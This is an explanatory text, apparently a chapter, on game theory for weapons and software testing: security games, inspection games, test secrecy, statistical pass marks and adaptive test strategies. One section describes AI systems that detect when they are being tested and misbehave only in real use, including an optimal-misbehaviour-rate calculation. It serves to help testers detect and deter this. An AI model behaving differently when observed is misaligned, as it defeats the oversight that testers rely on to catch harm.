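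The two solutions can differ when trials come in bundles. In Korzhyk and colleagues' example, a single patrol covers either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together. The attacker never wants targets 3 or 4. The defender gains if the attacker strikes target 1 and loses if it strikes target 2. If the attacker can see the plan, the defender should guard the first pair only half the time, which keeps target 1 attractive and gives the defender 9.5. If the attacker can't see it, guarding targets 3 and 4 is a waste, so in equilibrium the defender always guards the first pair. The attacker then prefers target 2 and the defender gets −2.

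Air marshals have this difficulty because they must fly home, so they cannot guard only the outward flight. Testers can usually skip part of a session, so the condition usually holds for them. In Korzhyk and colleagues' experiments on games that did not meet the condition, the Stackelberg plan was also an equilibrium plan in all but a tiny fraction of cases.

The agreement fails much more often when the attacker strikes several targets at once. In one of their games with two simultaneous attacks, the equilibrium plan puts all the defence on target 1, which the attacker will hit in any case, and the defender's payoff is −10. If the defender instead commits publicly to splitting the defence between targets 1 and 2, the second attack moves away from target 2, where it would do the most damage, and the payoff rises to −2.

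The depot avoids the problem when the two sides' values are exactly opposed. Suppose the enemy uses two different tactics on the same night. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the plan for one raid stays in equilibrium if doubling the enemy's probability for each tactic leaves none above 1. The largest probability is 15/31, for direct attack, which doubles to 30/31, just below 1. The plan of 0.61, 0.35 and 0.03 therefore stays in equilibrium, with a total loss of 7.74.

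### When the calculation becomes hard

*Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2010) shows that fast algorithms exist for some security games, while others are NP-hard. No known method is fast on every large case of an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Bundling scenarios into test packages is enough to make the best plan hard to find. If testers have 30 scenarios with equal losses, ten weeks on the range, and a fixed menu of packages that each test three scenarios in a week, they can bring the worst loss down to zero only if ten packages on the menu cover all 30 scenarios without overlapping. Deciding whether such a set exists is, in general, a classic NP-hard problem, so finding the best plan is at least as hard.

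*Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) shows that the Stackelberg plan is also NP-hard to compute when the attacker can strike several targets at once. Uncertainty about which of several adversary types the planner faces makes the problem NP-hard as well.

These results describe how the computation grows in the worst case. Standard optimisation software can still solve the problem exactly for a weapon with a few dozen scenarios, even with bundles. A planner with thousands of scenarios may have to accept an approximate plan and check its worst loss against the enemy's best response.

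### Randomised regression tests

Software teams rerun old tests after each change to see whether anything has broken. These regression tests pile up until there is no time to run them all, and developers often know which ones will run. Kukreja, Halfond and Tambe (2013), in *Randomizing Regression Tests Using Game Theory*, point out that developers close to a deadline can hand in poorly tested code for the parts that nobody will check. In their game, testers are the defender, developers are the attacker and the software's requirements are the targets.

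The simplest version of the game has one requirement, which the tester either tests or doesn't. The developer submits either poorly tested or fully tested code. Under the game's payoffs, the developer is indifferent between the two if the tester tests 60 per cent of the time, and is better off submitting fully tested code if the tester tests more often than that.

The larger example has five requirements and enough capacity to test one. Kukreja and colleagues solve it with an algorithm for security games and compare the result with picking a requirement at random with equal chances. Each payoff below is the average result if the developer skimps on that requirement.

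| Requirement | Test probability in the game | Developer, game | Tester, game | Developer, equal chances | Tester, equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.46 | −8.32 | 1.8 | −7.6 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 2.46 | −2.52 | 2.2 | −1.8 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 2.46 | 0.61 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 2.46 | −0.83 | 5.0 | −5.4 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 2.46 | −8.26 | 0.4 | −5.4 |

If every requirement has an equal chance of being tested, the developer skimps on requirement 4, gains 5 and leaves the tester with −5.4. The game's solution cuts the developer's gain to 2.46, whichever requirement it skimps on. The tester's payoff then depends on which one the developer picks. By the usual convention the developer picks requirement 3 and the tester gets 0.61. If it picked requirement 1 instead, the tester would get −8.32, which is worse than with equal chances.

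A tester could fix this with little loss by cutting the test probability for requirement 3 to 0.19 and spreading the difference over the others. The developer then prefers requirement 3 by half a point, and the tester still gets about 0.34. The fix works only if the tester knows the developer's payoffs to within about half a point, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure them that well.

Kukreja and colleagues hope that random testing will deter developers from handing in poor code. Their five-requirement example can't show this, because the developer in it can't choose to do honest work on all five requirements. They describe their 2013 paper as a new idea with an example application and leave trials on open-source projects for future work, so the paper has no evidence that random testing changes what developers do.

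### Overlapping tools and scarce reviewers

Checking a hardware design is a variant of the problem in which one verification tool can catch several kinds of planted fault and the tools overlap in what they catch. Suppose there are three kinds of fault and time to run one tool. Tool A catches faults 1 and 2, tool B catches 2 and 3, and tool C catches 1 and 3. An attacker who knows that the checker always runs A will plant fault 3. If the checker instead picks a tool at random with equal probability, it has a two-in-three chance of catching whichever fault the attacker plants.

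The probability of choosing each tool also matters. If the checker adds a tool D that catches only fault 1 and picks among all four tools with equal probability, the chances of catching fault 2 and fault 3 each drop to one half, so the checker does better to leave D out. Similarly, a test raid that combines decoys with many armed drones may expose flaws in two scenarios, and the planner should count it towards both.

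Tambe, who worked on several of the airport models, is also among the researchers who want to apply them to evaluating AI. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) consider an organisation that has too few reviewers to check a language model in fields such as coding, medicine and law. The fields are the targets and the reviewers are the resources. Solving the game determines how much effort each field gets, and the reviewers then attack the model in their field using their usual methods. The paper also suggests similar games for auditing training data and for deciding which model should handle which task. Kim and colleagues only propose these games and do not solve a model or run an experiment.

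In this scheme the adversary can represent either a real attacker who looks for lightly checked fields or uncertainty about where failures will occur. The two readings can lead to opposite plans. Suppose the model fails on 10 per cent of coding tasks, with a loss of 10 per failure, and on 1 per cent of medical tasks, with a loss of 50 per failure. Suppose also that there are enough reviewers to check one field fully. If failures come by chance, the expected losses per task are 1 and 0.5, and coding gets two-thirds of the effort in the security game. If an attacker can find the inputs that make the model fail, it doesn't matter how rare those inputs are, so the losses are 10 and 50 and medicine gets five-sixths.

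Even the first of those plans is more cautious than it needs to be if nobody is attacking, because a planner who wanted only the lowest average loss would then put every reviewer on coding. Kim and colleagues want the payoffs to reflect rare disasters rather than average error, which is a reason for caution even without an attacker, but they list how to set such payoffs as an unsolved problem.

The other problems on the list would be familiar to a weapons tester. Human experts, weaker AI models and automated checks make different kinds of mistakes, and there is no agreed way to treat them as resources in a single game. There are too few records of past attacks to show how attackers choose. Many tasks also combine several skills, so it isn't clear what should count as one target. Similarly, a raid that mixes decoys with armed drones fits neither of the depot's categories.

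## Testing a contractor who knows the test plan

The plan of 25 decoy raids, 14 saturation raids and one direct attack doesn't have to be hidden from the enemy, but showing it to the contractor can be a problem because the contractor can choose which flaws to remove before the trials begin. If it knows that only one flight will be a direct attack, it has little reason to assign engineers to fixing flaws that appear in direct attacks.

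### Why the plan is rarely secret

In developmental testing, the contractor's engineers often run the trials or work beside the crews who do, since few others can load the software or explain a failure. The contract lists the requirements and how the buyer will check each one, because a firm could hardly price the work otherwise. US law bars a contractor's employees from the operational tests of major programmes, except in jobs they would also do in combat, but by then the firm has usually seen the requirements and the rehearsals.

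A contractor that knows the test plan can prepare properly, and has less reason to complain of unfair treatment if it fails. But effort moves towards whatever counts in the test. *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era* looks for this in American schools, using results for individual questions from three states' mathematics and reading tests. A few parts of the curriculum predictably supplied a large share of the points, while others never appeared. Students did better on the parts that came up often. Teachers may have concentrated on predictable questions, though the pattern would also appear if examiners favoured topics that teachers already thought important.

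Volkswagen went much further with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the software recognised the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car runs on rollers. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Software can also be made to change its behaviour after testing ends. Kovařík and colleagues cite HP printers that accepted other firms' ink cartridges during testing, then rejected them after an update timed to take effect months later. An acceptance trial of the interceptor would miss such a change unless testers repeated some trials after each update.

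Weapons trials can be unrealistic without anyone cheating. In August 2000 Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, criticised the flight tests of the US national missile defence system as unrealistic. The target carried a beacon, and a range radar tracked it and supplied data for planning the interception. An interceptor developed under such conditions could come to depend on help that no enemy would provide.

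### Dresher's inspection game

In an inspection game, an inspector with few inspections faces another party that may gain by breaking the rules. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, analysed such a game for RAND. The inspector may examine a fixed number of items, such as weapons from an assembly line under a treaty that limits production. The same model also fits a buyer who receives interceptors in batches.

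Suppose the contractor delivers *n* monthly lots, and the tester can take apart at most *m* of them. The contractor may cheat once, by fitting a cheaper seeker throughout one lot. It sees every inspection, so it knows how many remain. The tester's payoff is 1 for catching the cheat, −1 for missing it and 0 if the contractor never cheats, and the game is zero-sum.

Write *v*(*n*, *m*) for the value of the game to the tester. At the first lot, the two sides face this table:

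| Tester's payoff | Contractor complies | Contractor cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect** | *v*(*n*−1, *m*−1) | 1 |
| **Don't inspect** | *v*(*n*−1, *m*) | −1 |

If the contractor complies, the game continues with one lot fewer, and with one inspection fewer if the tester has used one. Let the tester inspect with probability *p*. Against a cheat, the tester's average payoff is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. Against compliance, it is *p v*(*n*−1, *m*−1) + (1 − *p*) *v*(*n*−1, *m*). Setting the two equal gives

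$$p=\frac{1+v(n-1,m)}{2+v(n-1,m)-v(n-1,m-1)},\qquad v(n,m)=2p-1=\frac{v(n-1,m-1)+v(n-1,m)}{2+v(n-1,m)-v(n-1,m-1)} .$$

With no inspections left, the contractor cheats safely, so *v*(*n*, 0) = −1. With an inspection for every lot, it never cheats, so *v*(*n*, *n*) = 0. For two lots and one inspection, *v*(1, 0) = −1 and *v*(1, 1) = 0, so *v*(2, 1) = −1/3 and the tester inspects the first lot with probability 1/3. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives a general solution that produces the same value and probability for this case.

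| Inspections for four lots | Chance of inspecting the first lot | Value to the tester |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 2 | 0.36 | −0.27 |
| 3 | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

The second inspection is worth nearly as much as the first, and the fourth is worth very little. With only one inspection, the tester should use it on each of the first three lots with probability 1/5 and save it for the last lot with probability 2/5. Saving it isn't a waste, because a contractor who reaches the last lot and sees that the inspection is still available won't cheat.

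For a single violation, von Stengel's solution is

$$v(n,m)=-\binom{n-1}{m}\Big/\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{n}{i}\,b^{\,m-i},$$

where *b* is the penalty for a caught cheat as a multiple of the gain from an undetected one. Dresher's payoffs correspond to *b* = 1. At *b* = 10, the value for four lots and one inspection improves from −0.60 to −0.21, and the tester saves the inspection for the last lot 11 times in 14.

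The tester doesn't normally know whether the contractor has already cheated in a lot that nobody inspected. In Dresher's game this makes no difference, because nothing the tester does after a successful cheat can matter, so the tester can act as if the cheat is still to come. Von Stengel extends the result to a contractor who may cheat several times for different rewards, as long as the penalty is always the same multiple of the reward. The tester can then set the inspection probabilities without knowing how often the contractor means to cheat, although the tester's losses still depend on it. With four lots and one inspection, a contractor who cheats as often as it can lowers the game's value to the tester from −0.60 to −1.20.

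### Announcing the odds

In Dresher's model the tester gains from catching a cheat, but a real army that finds a faulty lot has lost time and interceptors and would have preferred an honest delivery. Michael Maschler therefore dropped the zero-sum assumption in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (1966) and made the inspector the leader of a Stackelberg game, who may announce the probabilities of inspection in advance. The other side can't make a matching announcement, because it has promised to obey the rules and can hardly announce that it might break them.

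Suppose again that there are two lots and one inspection. The contractor gains 1 from an undetected cheat and loses 1 if caught. The army loses 1 if a faulty lot goes undetected and 0.5 if the tester catches it. Without an announcement, the tester inspects the first lot one time in three, and the contractor cheats on that lot two times in three. The army unknowingly accepts a faulty lot 56 per cent of the time, and its average loss is 0.67.

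Now the tester announces a 34 per cent chance of inspecting the first lot. If the contractor cheats at once, it gains 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 on average. If it delivers an honest first lot, there is a 34 per cent chance that the tester will use up the inspection, leaving the contractor free to cheat on the second. Waiting gains 0.34 on average, so the contractor waits. The army accepts a faulty lot 34 per cent of the time and its average loss falls to 0.34, although the tester inspects almost exactly as often as before. Von Stengel proves the same result for any number of lots, inspections and intended violations, with the contractor obeying the rules while inspections remain and cheating once they have run out.

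A fixed number of inspections has a serious weakness, because the contractor can cheat safely once they are used up. Suppose the penalty for being caught is three times the gain from cheating, and the contractor delivers four lots and faces one inspection. Even if the inspector announces the inspection probabilities in advance, the contractor will deliver an average of 0.86 faulty lots, all of them after the inspection. The inspector can fix this by deciding at random, separately for each lot, whether to inspect it. If the chance of inspection is exactly one in four, cheating gains 1 with probability 3/4 and loses 3 with probability 1/4, so it breaks even. With a slightly higher chance, cheating loses on average for every lot.

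The separate draws lead to about one inspection on average, as the fixed schedule did, but the number varies. In about 5 per cent of programmes the testers would have to inspect three or four lots. A manager who can't exceed the budget can't make this promise, so a small reserve fund may improve quality more than another scheduled inspection. Von Stengel mentions a similar idea for treaties, where the parties agree on an overall frequency of inspection and a public device for choosing at random.

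### When announced odds fail to deter

As with any Stackelberg commitment, announced odds deter only if the contractor believes them, so it needs a way to check them. A short record of inspections is weak evidence, because even if testers keep to a promised one-in-four chance, ten batches in a row will go uninspected 6 per cent of the time. Testers should therefore draw lots in front of the contractor's representative, after the firm has sealed the batch. The contractor can then see that the draw is fair but can't change the batch in response.

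Dresher and Maschler's analysis also relies on an inspection always finding the violation. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, drop this assumption. They write λ for the chance that an inspection catches a violator, *l* for the gain from an undetected violation and *f* for the fine. Cheating then stops paying only if the chance of inspection is at least

$$\frac{l}{\lambda\,(l+f)} .$$

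Suppose the cheap seeker makes an interceptor fail on one flight in ten, and the testers fly five interceptors from each lot they inspect instead of taking them apart. They then have a 41 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. If the fine is three times the gain from cheating, they have to inspect 61 per cent of lots to deter it, compared with 25 per cent when they take the interceptors apart. If the fine equals the gain, cheating pays even if they inspect every lot.

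A contractor can also choose the kind of cheating that the test is worst at detecting. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir's approach to this problem, in which the inspector fixes an acceptable rate of false alarms and then picks the test with the smallest worst-case chance of missing a violation. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys such models and treats inspection as an extension of statistical testing to cases where someone may be tampering with the data. The false-alarm limit matters at the depot because an honest contractor's interceptors also fail, and a firm that expects punishment for those failures has less reason to be honest.

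Penalties are also often less certain than they look in the contract. If the army needs interceptors urgently and has no other supplier, it may only make the firm replace the faulty lot. If the army imposes the fine only half the time, the required inspection rate rises from 25 to 40 per cent if inspections always detect the violation, and to 98 per cent if testers rely on five flights per lot. Announcing the odds of inspection therefore works much better against violations that are easy to prove, such as a substituted part, than against a slight loss of performance that the firm can blame on the weather.

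### Publishing the test or hiding it

So far the tester has announced the odds of each test but kept the selected test secret. Publishing the exact test can be better. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares examinations with the policing of speed limits. If a few police cars hide along a long road, drivers with much to gain from speeding will speed everywhere, but if the police publish their locations, those drivers will slow down at least there. He concludes that incentives need to be concentrated where people find the desired action burdensome, so students who find learning hard need to be told exactly what the test requires.

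Suppose the interceptor has a fault in each of ten scenarios, and the testers have time to test three. The contractor loses 5 for each fault they find. If it doesn't know which three they will choose, each unrepaired fault costs it 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 on average. It therefore repairs every fault if a repair costs 1 and none if a repair costs 2.

| Scenarios the contractor repairs | Each repair costs 1 | Each repair costs 2 |
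|---|---|---|
| Publish the three scenarios | 3 | 3 |
| Hide which three of the ten | 10 | 0 |
| Publish a shortlist of seven, hide which three | 7 | 7 |

Secrecy gives both the best result and the worst. The shortlist does well in both columns because each scenario on it has a three-in-seven chance of being tested, so the contractor loses 2.14 on average for each fault left unrepaired. Testers who can't estimate the contractor's costs, as is usual, should probably prefer a shortlist. In general, the shortlist can contain up to *mF*/*c* scenarios, where *m* is the number the testers can examine, *F* the loss per fault found and *c* the cost of a repair.

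The contractor will neglect the three scenarios left off the list, so testers should omit the ones where failure would do the least harm. They should give the list to the contractor in confidence, because it would also be useful to the enemy. The calculation assumes that the contractor knows where its faults are or can find them for the stated cost. If it doesn't, a hidden test penalizes it for bad luck and reveals the faults too late.

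### Pass marks that keep weak weapons away

A contractor may know that its weapon is poor and submit it for testing anyway, hoping for a lucky pass. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, works out how strict a test has to be to prevent this when the firm pays for the trial and profits from approval. A regulator who commits to a simple statistical test can screen out every undesirable applicant by setting the false-approval rate equal to the cost of the trial divided by the firm's benefit from approval. Tetenov estimates this rate at about 15 per cent for an average Phase III drug trial, the large final trial before approval, which is much looser than the conventional 5 per cent.

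Suppose the army doesn't want an interceptor that stops half its targets or fewer. The contractor would earn 20 million dollars from the sale, and the trial costs it 3 million, so it can't expect to profit from entering such a weapon if the chance of passing is at most 3/20, or 15 per cent. With a pass mark of 13 hits in 20 flights, a 50 per cent weapon has a 13 per cent chance of passing. That chance is worth 2.6 million, less than the cost of the trial, so the contractor stays out. An 80 per cent weapon passes 97 per cent of the time. Raising the mark to 15 hits would cut that to 80 per cent, and would cut a 70 per cent weapon's chance from 77 per cent to 42. Allowing repeat attempts doesn't undermine the result, because each one costs a contractor with a weak weapon more than it can expect to gain.

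In weapons buying, the government often pays for the trial. If entering costs the firm nothing, even a 1 per cent chance of a lucky pass is worth taking, and no ordinary pass mark will keep weak weapons away. The army could ask for a deposit and return it after a pass. With a deposit of 4 million dollars and a profit of 20 million, a false-approval rate of up to 4/24, or 17 per cent, is enough to deter a firm with a weak weapon. A larger profit requires a lower rate. If a contract is worth 200 million to a firm that pays 3 million for the trial, the rate must be no higher than 1.5 per cent, which requires a pass mark of 16 hits in 20.

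*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, by Stephen Bates and colleagues (2022), extends the idea by making the reward depend on the strength of the evidence. The army might place a small order, worth 8 million dollars to the firm, after 12 to 14 hits, and a large one, worth 50 million, after 15 or more. A firm with a 50 per cent weapon would expect to earn 2.9 million, less than the 3 million it would pay to enter. A firm with a good weapon could still get the small order after an unlucky trial.

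Contractors often want approval for several uses from one trial. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, show that the right correction for testing several claims depends on how research costs grow with the number of claims. Suppose approvals for day, night and rain use are worth 20 million dollars each. If one 3-million-dollar trial covers all three, the false-approval rate for each has to fall from 15 to 5 per cent, because a firm with a weak system gets three chances at approval for the cost of one trial. If each use needs its own 3-million-dollar trial, the rate can stay at 15 per cent.

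All these pass marks screen firms only by how well their weapons do in the trial, so a weapon that excels in the trial's conditions can pass even if it does poorly elsewhere. Testers therefore also need the shortlist or some other way to hide the choice of conditions from firms.

### Faults that a manufacturer plants

A chip factory may sabotage its product by inserting a hardware trojan, a malicious change to the chip that stays inactive until preset conditions trigger it. Saad, Sanjab and colleagues (2017), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Game*, model a manufacturer who inserts one of several types of trojan and an agency that has the resources to test for only some of them. If the agency tests for the right type, it always finds the trojan and the manufacturer pays a fine. Otherwise, the agency suffers the damage. The game is zero-sum, and both sides randomise.

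Suppose the interceptor's guidance chip could contain a trojan that disables the interceptor in flight (damage 12), shortens its range (damage 6) or corrupts its log (damage 3), and the army can test for only one of these three types.

| Fine | Chance of testing for each type (disable, range, log) | Army's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64, 0.36, 0 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.51, 0.32, 0.17 | 0.8 |
| 13 | 0.48, 0.32, 0.19 | −0.1 |

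With a small fine, the log trojan does too little damage to be worth testing for. As the fine rises, the army spreads its tests more evenly and its average loss shrinks, reaching zero at a fine of about 12.7. Above that, the manufacturer would do better to insert nothing, a choice that Saad and colleagues' game leaves out. If the game included that choice, a large enough fine would prevent the sabotage, and the test would serve mainly to make the fine believable.

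Much therefore depends on whether the fine would deter the factory. In the model, the fine includes lost contracts and damaged reputation, which would worry a commercial factory. A factory acting for a hostile government might accept any such loss, so the army should assume a fine near zero when planning against it.

Saad and colleagues also allow for people who misjudge probabilities. They use prospect theory, which describes how people make risky choices, to model each side as acting on a distorted view of the probabilities of the other's choices. They compute the equilibrium by fictitious play, a method in which each side repeatedly responds to how often the other has made each choice. Their simulations suggest that such distortions can produce outcomes the standard theory would not predict. However, an agency shouldn't rely on a manufacturer to overestimate a small chance of detection,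 because the minimax probabilities limit the agency's losses without any assumption about the manufacturer's psychology.

### Software that behaves differently when tested

Kovařík and colleagues calculate how much testing can achieve against an AI system that gains by misbehaving in use and that testers will reject after a single offence. If the system can't tell testing from use, it must misbehave at the same rate in both. In their example, with 1,000 tests and a system that gains nothing from behaving well, its best rate is about one time in 1,000. At that rate it has a 37 per cent chance of passing the tests, and if it passes, it misbehaves about ten times in the next 10,000 uses. For the depot's 40 flights, the same calculation gives a rate of one offence in 41 flights and again a 37 per cent chance of passing. More tests help in this case because they lower the system's best rate of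 misbehaviour.

The result changes when some situations reveal whether the system is being tested. If real raids often include something that never appears on the range, such as heavy jamming from several directions, the system can behave perfectly until it meets that clue, and extra range flights won't expose it. A clue that appears on some range flights but never in war does less harm, because a system that doesn't see it will infer that it is probably in real use, misbehave, and sometimes get caught on range flights without the clue. So testers should put the features of war into trials, even if they can't remove every trace of the range.

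Selection alone can produce such behaviour. In one experiment that Kovařík and colleagues cite, researchers evolving digital organisms tried to weed out fast replicators by checking replication rates in particular test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly the rest of the time. A contractor who adjusts the interceptor's software after every failed flight until it passes is applying much the same selection, perhaps without realising it.

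Testers can look for the effect by holding back some raids that the contractor never uses for repairs. Suppose the interceptor stops 18 of 20 familiar raids and 12 of 20 held-back raids, and the two sets are equally difficult. If its true success rate were 75 per cent on both sets, it would do at least this much better on the familiar raids only about 2 per cent of the time.

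## Tests that respond to the system move by move

Even a raid that the contractor has never seen is a fixed script if the target flies the same path whatever the interceptor does. Scripts are easy to repeat, but they can miss the situation the tester wants to see. Suppose the testers want to know whether the interceptor breaks off a chase when a civilian aircraft crosses its path, and they use a second drone with a light aircraft's transponder as the aircraft. The software launches the interceptor either early, 10 seconds after the radar detects the target, or late, at 35 seconds, and a chase lasts 12 to 20 seconds. If the script sends the aircraft across at 20 seconds, it will meet an early chase, but a late-firing interceptor will still be on its launcher. No single crossing time works for both. If the software fires early five times in eight, the script wastes about 15 of the 40 flights.

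A tester who waits for the launch before sending the aircraft can use all 40. The test is then a strategy, a rule that gives the tester's next move for every way the test could have gone so far.

### A game on a graph

To find such a strategy, the planner draws the trial as a graph. Each state describes the trial at one moment, and either the tester or the software chooses the move to the next state. The tester wins if the trial reaches a chosen state, in this case the crossing during a chase. Suppose the interceptor's specification allows the software to leave a lone drone to the garrison's guns, but requires it to launch one or two interceptors when two objects approach together.

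| State | Who moves | Possible next states | Round added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: range clear, nothing launched | tester | B (send one drone), C (send a drone and a decoy) | 3 |
| B: one drone approaching | software | D (launch), E (hold) | 5 |
| C: drone and decoy approaching | software | D (launch one), F (launch two) | 2 |
| D: one interceptor chasing | tester | G (send the aircraft), I (let the chase finish) | 1 |
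| E: drone close, nothing launched | tester | A (turn the drone back), H (press on) | 4 |
| F: two interceptors chasing | tester | G (send the aircraft), I (let the chase finish) | 1 |
| G: aircraft crosses during a chase | – | the tester has won | 0 |
| H: drone about to strike | software | D (launch), I (leave it to the guns) | never |
| I: trial over without a crossing | – | the tester has lost | never |

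The last column comes from working backwards from G. In each round, the planner adds every tester state with at least one move into the set collected so far, and every software state whose moves all lead into it:

$$W_{k+1}=W_k\cup\{s \text{ (tester)}: \text{some successor of } s \text{ is in } W_k\}\cup\{s \text{ (software)}: \text{every successor of } s \text{ is in } W_k\}.$$

D and F enter the set in round 1 because the tester can send the aircraft across from either state. C enters in round 2 because both of the software's choices there lead to D or F. A enters in round 3 because the tester can choose to move from A to C. When no more states can be added, the set contains exactly the states from which the tester can force the crossing.

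The winning strategy from A is to send the drone with the decoy and then send the aircraft as soon as anything launches. If a trial has already started with a lone drone and the software holds its fire, the tester should turn the drone back and start again, because continuing leads to H, where the software can end the trial without launching.

The software might also do something the specification forbids, such as launching nothing at C. The tester then misses the crossing but has found a fault.

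### When the tester needs cooperation

Suppose the specification lets the software leave any object to the guns, so C can also lead to I. The backward calculation stops after round 1 with only D, F and G, and the tester can't force the crossing from the start. But the tester can still send a lone drone, turn it back whenever the software holds, and send it again. This fails only if the software holds every time. If the software launches with probability one half on each approach, the tester needs two approaches on average.

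A planner should therefore do the calculation twice, first assuming the software always makes the choice least helpful to the tester, then assuming it sometimes makes a helpful one. If the tester wins only in the second case, the test plan needs a limit on the number of attempts.

### Test cases as strategies

The two sides take turns in the graph, but on a range they can act at the same moment. For example, the chase may end just as the tester sends the aircraft. *Tester versus Bug* (van den Bos and Stoelinga, 2018) handles such clashes by having both players propose a move at once and adding a rule for whose move takes effect. It formalises four such rules from the testing literature.

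| Rule | If both sides act at once | Can the tester still force the crossing from D? |
|---|---|---|
| Input-eager | the tester's move takes effect | yes |
| Output-eager | the system's move takes effect | no |
| Nondeterministic | either may, with no guarantee | no |
| Input-fair | either may, but the tester succeeds after finitely many tries | yes, with repeats |

They prove that the pattern in the last column holds in general. For any state the tester wants to reach, a winning strategy exists under the input-eager rule exactly when one exists under the input-fair rule, and the other two rules are equivalent in the same way. A tester who sometimes gets to act, but has no guarantee of it, can therefore force the game into no more states than a tester against whom the system always acts first.

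Van den Bos and Stoelinga also prove that test cases correspond one-to-one with strategies that eventually stop and depend only on what the tester has observed. Planners can therefore use game-solving algorithms to write tests without losing any that an ordinary method could have produced.

Their definition of a correct system is a standard one called input-output conformance. Write *out*(*X* after *σ*) for everything that *X* might do next after a sequence of events *σ*. The weapon conforms to its specification if, for every sequence *σ* that the specification covers,

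$$out(\text{weapon after }\sigma)\subseteq out(\text{specification after }\sigma).$$

An interceptor that always launches once at C conforms, even though the specification also allows it to launch twice. Under the nondeterministic rule, conformance is equivalent to alternating trace inclusion, a relation between games that is a form of alternating refinement. Roughly, any set of event sequences the weapon can force in its own game must be one it could also force in the specification's game. Because conformance is a claim about every covered sequence, 40 flights can refute it but not prove it.

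Doing nothing counts as an output, and a tester can observe it only by waiting. If the tester stops waiting after 30 seconds, a launch at 35 seconds looks like no launch, and at C the tester would wrongly fail the weapon.

Van den Bos and Stoelinga concede that modeling testing as a game against a hostile system is too pessimistic, since real software isn't trying to frustrate the tester. But its responses may still hinder the test, and the tester seldom knows how often they will.

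### Clocks

The graph leaves out how long each move takes. Suppose the aircraft waits 8 seconds of flight from the crossing point and the tester needs 2 seconds to notice a launch. The aircraft then crosses 10 seconds after launch, before the shortest chase ends at 12 seconds. If it has to wait 15 seconds away, it crosses at 17 seconds and misses any chase that ends sooner, although the graph still shows D as a winning state.

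Timed games add clocks to the states and limits on when each move can happen. The best-known tools for them are the UPPAAL programs from Uppsala University in Sweden and Aalborg University in Denmark. One of them, UPPAAL TIGA, computes winning strategies. In 2008 Alexandre David, Kim Larsen and colleagues used it to turn such strategies into tests of real-time software, and where none existed they looked for strategies that win if the system cooperates. Before booking the range, the testers at the depot could use this calculation to find how close the aircraft must wait.

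### Covering as many states as possible

Testers may want to see as much of the software's behaviour as they can, rather than one particular situation. *Coverage Games for Testing Nondeterministic Systems* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2013) analyses a game in which the tester tries to visit as many states as possible and the system tries to limit that number. The coverage guarantee is the largest number of states the tester can be sure of visiting. A tester who visits fewer has run the tests badly, but visiting every state may be impossible.

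One of their examples has four states. In a version adapted to the depot, the tester opens with a direct attack or with decoys, which puts the software in direct mode or decoy mode. The software then reassesses and goes into either mode. If it always returns to the mode it has just left, the tester sees only three of the four states: the start, one mode and the reassessment. Software that keeps no memory of how the raid began always makes the same choice after reassessing, so a tester who opens with the attack that triggers the other mode sees all four. A tester who can reset the software and open differently will also see all four, whatever the software remembers.

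Deciding whether the system can limit coverage to a given number of states is NP-complete. This means the problem is NP-hard, but when the system can do it, a short description of its strategy lets anyone check the claim quickly. The problem remains NP-complete when restarts are allowed. A related game, which counts labels attached to the states, is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder. The tester's best strategy can't, in general, be described as simply as the system's. It may therefore be easier to show that a coverage target is out of reach than to write down a plan that achieves the best possible coverage.

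### Building the test environment from a specification

Researchers can draw the graph by hand when it has nine states. For larger systems, they compute the test from requirements written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always stay inside the range" or "eventually land".

*Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Bloem, Fey and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which the tester also states which simple kinds of fault to look for. The method then computes a strategy that will reveal such a fault if the system has one. Bloem and colleagues argue that these tests catch more complex bugs too. On a safety-critical component of a real satellite, their strategies could detect bugs that are hard to find with random testing.

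Describing faults in advance becomes unmanageable for a whole robot, according to a group led from the California Institute of Technology, which describes the desired situation instead. The robot has a goal, which it knows, and the tester has an objective, which the robot doesn't know. The tester closes routes so that every run in which the robot reaches its goal also achieves the test objective:

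$$\sigma \models \varphi_{\text{goal}} \;\Rightarrow\; \sigma \models \varphi_{\text{test}} .$$

Here σ is a run, and ⊨ means that the run satisfies the formula. The tester must also leave the robot a way to succeed, and should restrict it as little as possible. The group calls the setting semi-cooperative because the robot helps the test by heading for its goal, but it isn't given the test objective and so doesn't work toward it.

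The calculation treats possible runs as water flowing through pipes. It closes enough pipes to stop all flow that bypasses the test situation, while keeping the flow through that situation as large as possible. Suppose an interceptor whose target has turned away can fly home by five separate routes, two of which cross an area where the testers jam satellite navigation. Closing the other three forces the interceptor through the jamming but lets its software choose between two routes. Closing one of the jammed routes as well would still force it through, but would leave the software no choice of route.

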